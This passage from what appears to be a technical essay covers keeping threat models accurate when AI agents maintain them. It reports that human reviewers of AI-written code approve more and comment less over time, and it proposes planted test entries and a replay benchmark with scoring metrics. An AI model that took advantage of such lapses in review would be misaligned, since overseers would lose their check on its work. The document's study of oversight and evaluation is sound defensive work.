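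*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. Over time, they approved more of it and wrote 28% fewer comments on individual lines. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which the study takes as a sign that they were inspecting the code less carefully. Well-founded trust in the agents or too much work might also explain the changes. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) likewise found that approvals rose gradually. The language of the comments didn't deteriorate, so a manager who read them would probably not notice the change.

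In the formula, d therefore falls from month to month. A team that planted false entries only when it introduced the tool would know only how careful its reviewers were at the start. It could instead plant a few every month and track how many the reviewers catch. If the catch rate drops, the team can give the job to someone else for a while, or stop sending reviewers changes that no rule uses. These remedies are sensible and take little effort, but neither study shows that they keep people alert for a year.

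### Fresh facts and old rules

A threat model with current facts can still miss new attacks if nobody has updated its rules. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that today's threat models might become obsolete as AI systems advance.

*Emerging Challenges* hints at how this looks in practice. It applied three methods published in 2024 to a company's system for processing customers' mail and compared the results with the OWASP list of ten risks for applications that use language models. Nine of the ten risks applied to the system, but none of the methods found any threats for five of those nine, including excessive agency and risks from outside suppliers. The system's diagram covered 27 data flows, so a lack of detail is unlikely to be the main reason. The methods may have been too narrow from the start rather than out of date, but a team relying on them would have had the same gaps either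 way.

An assumption can become outdated, just as a rule can. *Threat Models over Space and Time* tested the desktop versions of six messaging apps by giving an attacker brief access to them. It concludes that designers need to redraw trust boundaries to match who administers each device.

The remedy is to give rules, as well as facts, an owner and a review date. When someone publishes a new attack, the owner writes a rule for it and runs the rule on the saved facts, which takes seconds. Every few months, the owner can also check how many of ten recently published attacks the existing rules can express. If they can express only four, rereading the code more often won't help much. No one has published measurements of how well this works.

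### What a recent date proves

People trust a threat model with a recent date, but the date doesn't prove that the model is accurate, just as it doesn't for a design document. In Ghimire and Damian's study, most of the broken dependency rules had never been true, so a reader who trusted the newest rules would have been wrong about many of them.

Each fact should therefore have two dates, one for when somebody last changed it and one for when somebody last compared it with evidence. The second date should include a note of what the evidence was. "Checked on 3 November: a test payment of €501 failed" is far more useful than "updated on 3 November". For a defence, it makes sense to do this check on the day the team adds the entry, because nearly a fifth of the dependency rules would have failed it.

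A program can help find outdated documents by comparing dates. *Codified Context* (2026), an account of one large project built with AI agents, describes a script that warns the agent when source files have changed but the matching specification hasn't. Outdated specifications had misled the project's agents at least twice. In one case, an agent calculated damage in a game from figures the developers had already moved elsewhere. The code looked fine, and the error appeared only in testing. Such a script can't check whether an updated specification is correct.

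### Replaying a project's history

Researchers could measure accuracy over time by replaying a year of changes to a real project. Two people would first write down the true facts about the system at the end of each month, working separately and then resolving their differences. They would need access to the cloud settings and permissions as well as the code. If there were 200 facts and each took two minutes to check, the twelve monthly snapshots would take each person about 80 hours, plus the time to draw up the first list.

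The program under test would start with the correct facts for the first snapshot. It would then receive every change in its original order, without seeing any later ones. At the end of each month, the researchers would compare its threat model with the answer key:

| What they count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Facts that changed in the real system | c |
| Changed facts that the program corrected | d |
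| Unchanged true facts that the program made wrong | f |
| Old errors that an audit repaired | r |
| New facts that the program never added | Omissions, which the formula ignores |
| False defences, and real attack paths that disappeared | The errors most likely to do harm |

The test should have at least four versions: no updates, partial updates, a full rebuild after every change, and partial updates with a monthly audit. Each version needs several runs because a language model's output varies. The project should be private or very recent, since a model's training data may include a well-known project's later code.

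The project's own history can't replace the two annotators. People who compared Gao and colleagues' flags with later README edits judged that 21.5% of the matching flags were updates developers had overlooked at the time (6.1% on the strictest reading). Scoring against the history alone would have counted these as false alarms. Automatic checks aren't good enough either, because only 42% of the paths in instruction files that Ghimire and Damian's program couldn't find were real errors.

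The scoring also has to allow for new names. *Keeping Code-Aware LLMs Fresh* (2025) distinguishes moved or renamed files, formatting-only edits, and edits that change what the program does. A threat model that still uses a tool's old name is less wrong than one that lists the tool as unable to spend money when it can, so it should score higher.

One project wouldn't be enough to estimate f precisely. With 200 facts and a c of 3%, about 72 facts would change in a year, enough to measure a d of 90% to within roughly 7 percentage points. But an f of 0.2% would produce only about five damaged facts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07% to 0.5%. Ten projects would give a much better estimate. A shorter test wouldn't be enough either, because early results can be misleading. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but 48%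 and 64% after 20.

A developer could also adapt Laban and colleagues' method into a test that needs no annotators. The developer adds the booking tool to the trip planner, lets the program update the threat model, then removes the tool and lets the program update it again. The final threat model should exactly match the original, and any difference is an error introduced by the updates. A program that ignored both changes would also pass, so the developer has to check that the false payment was on the list of threats after the first update.
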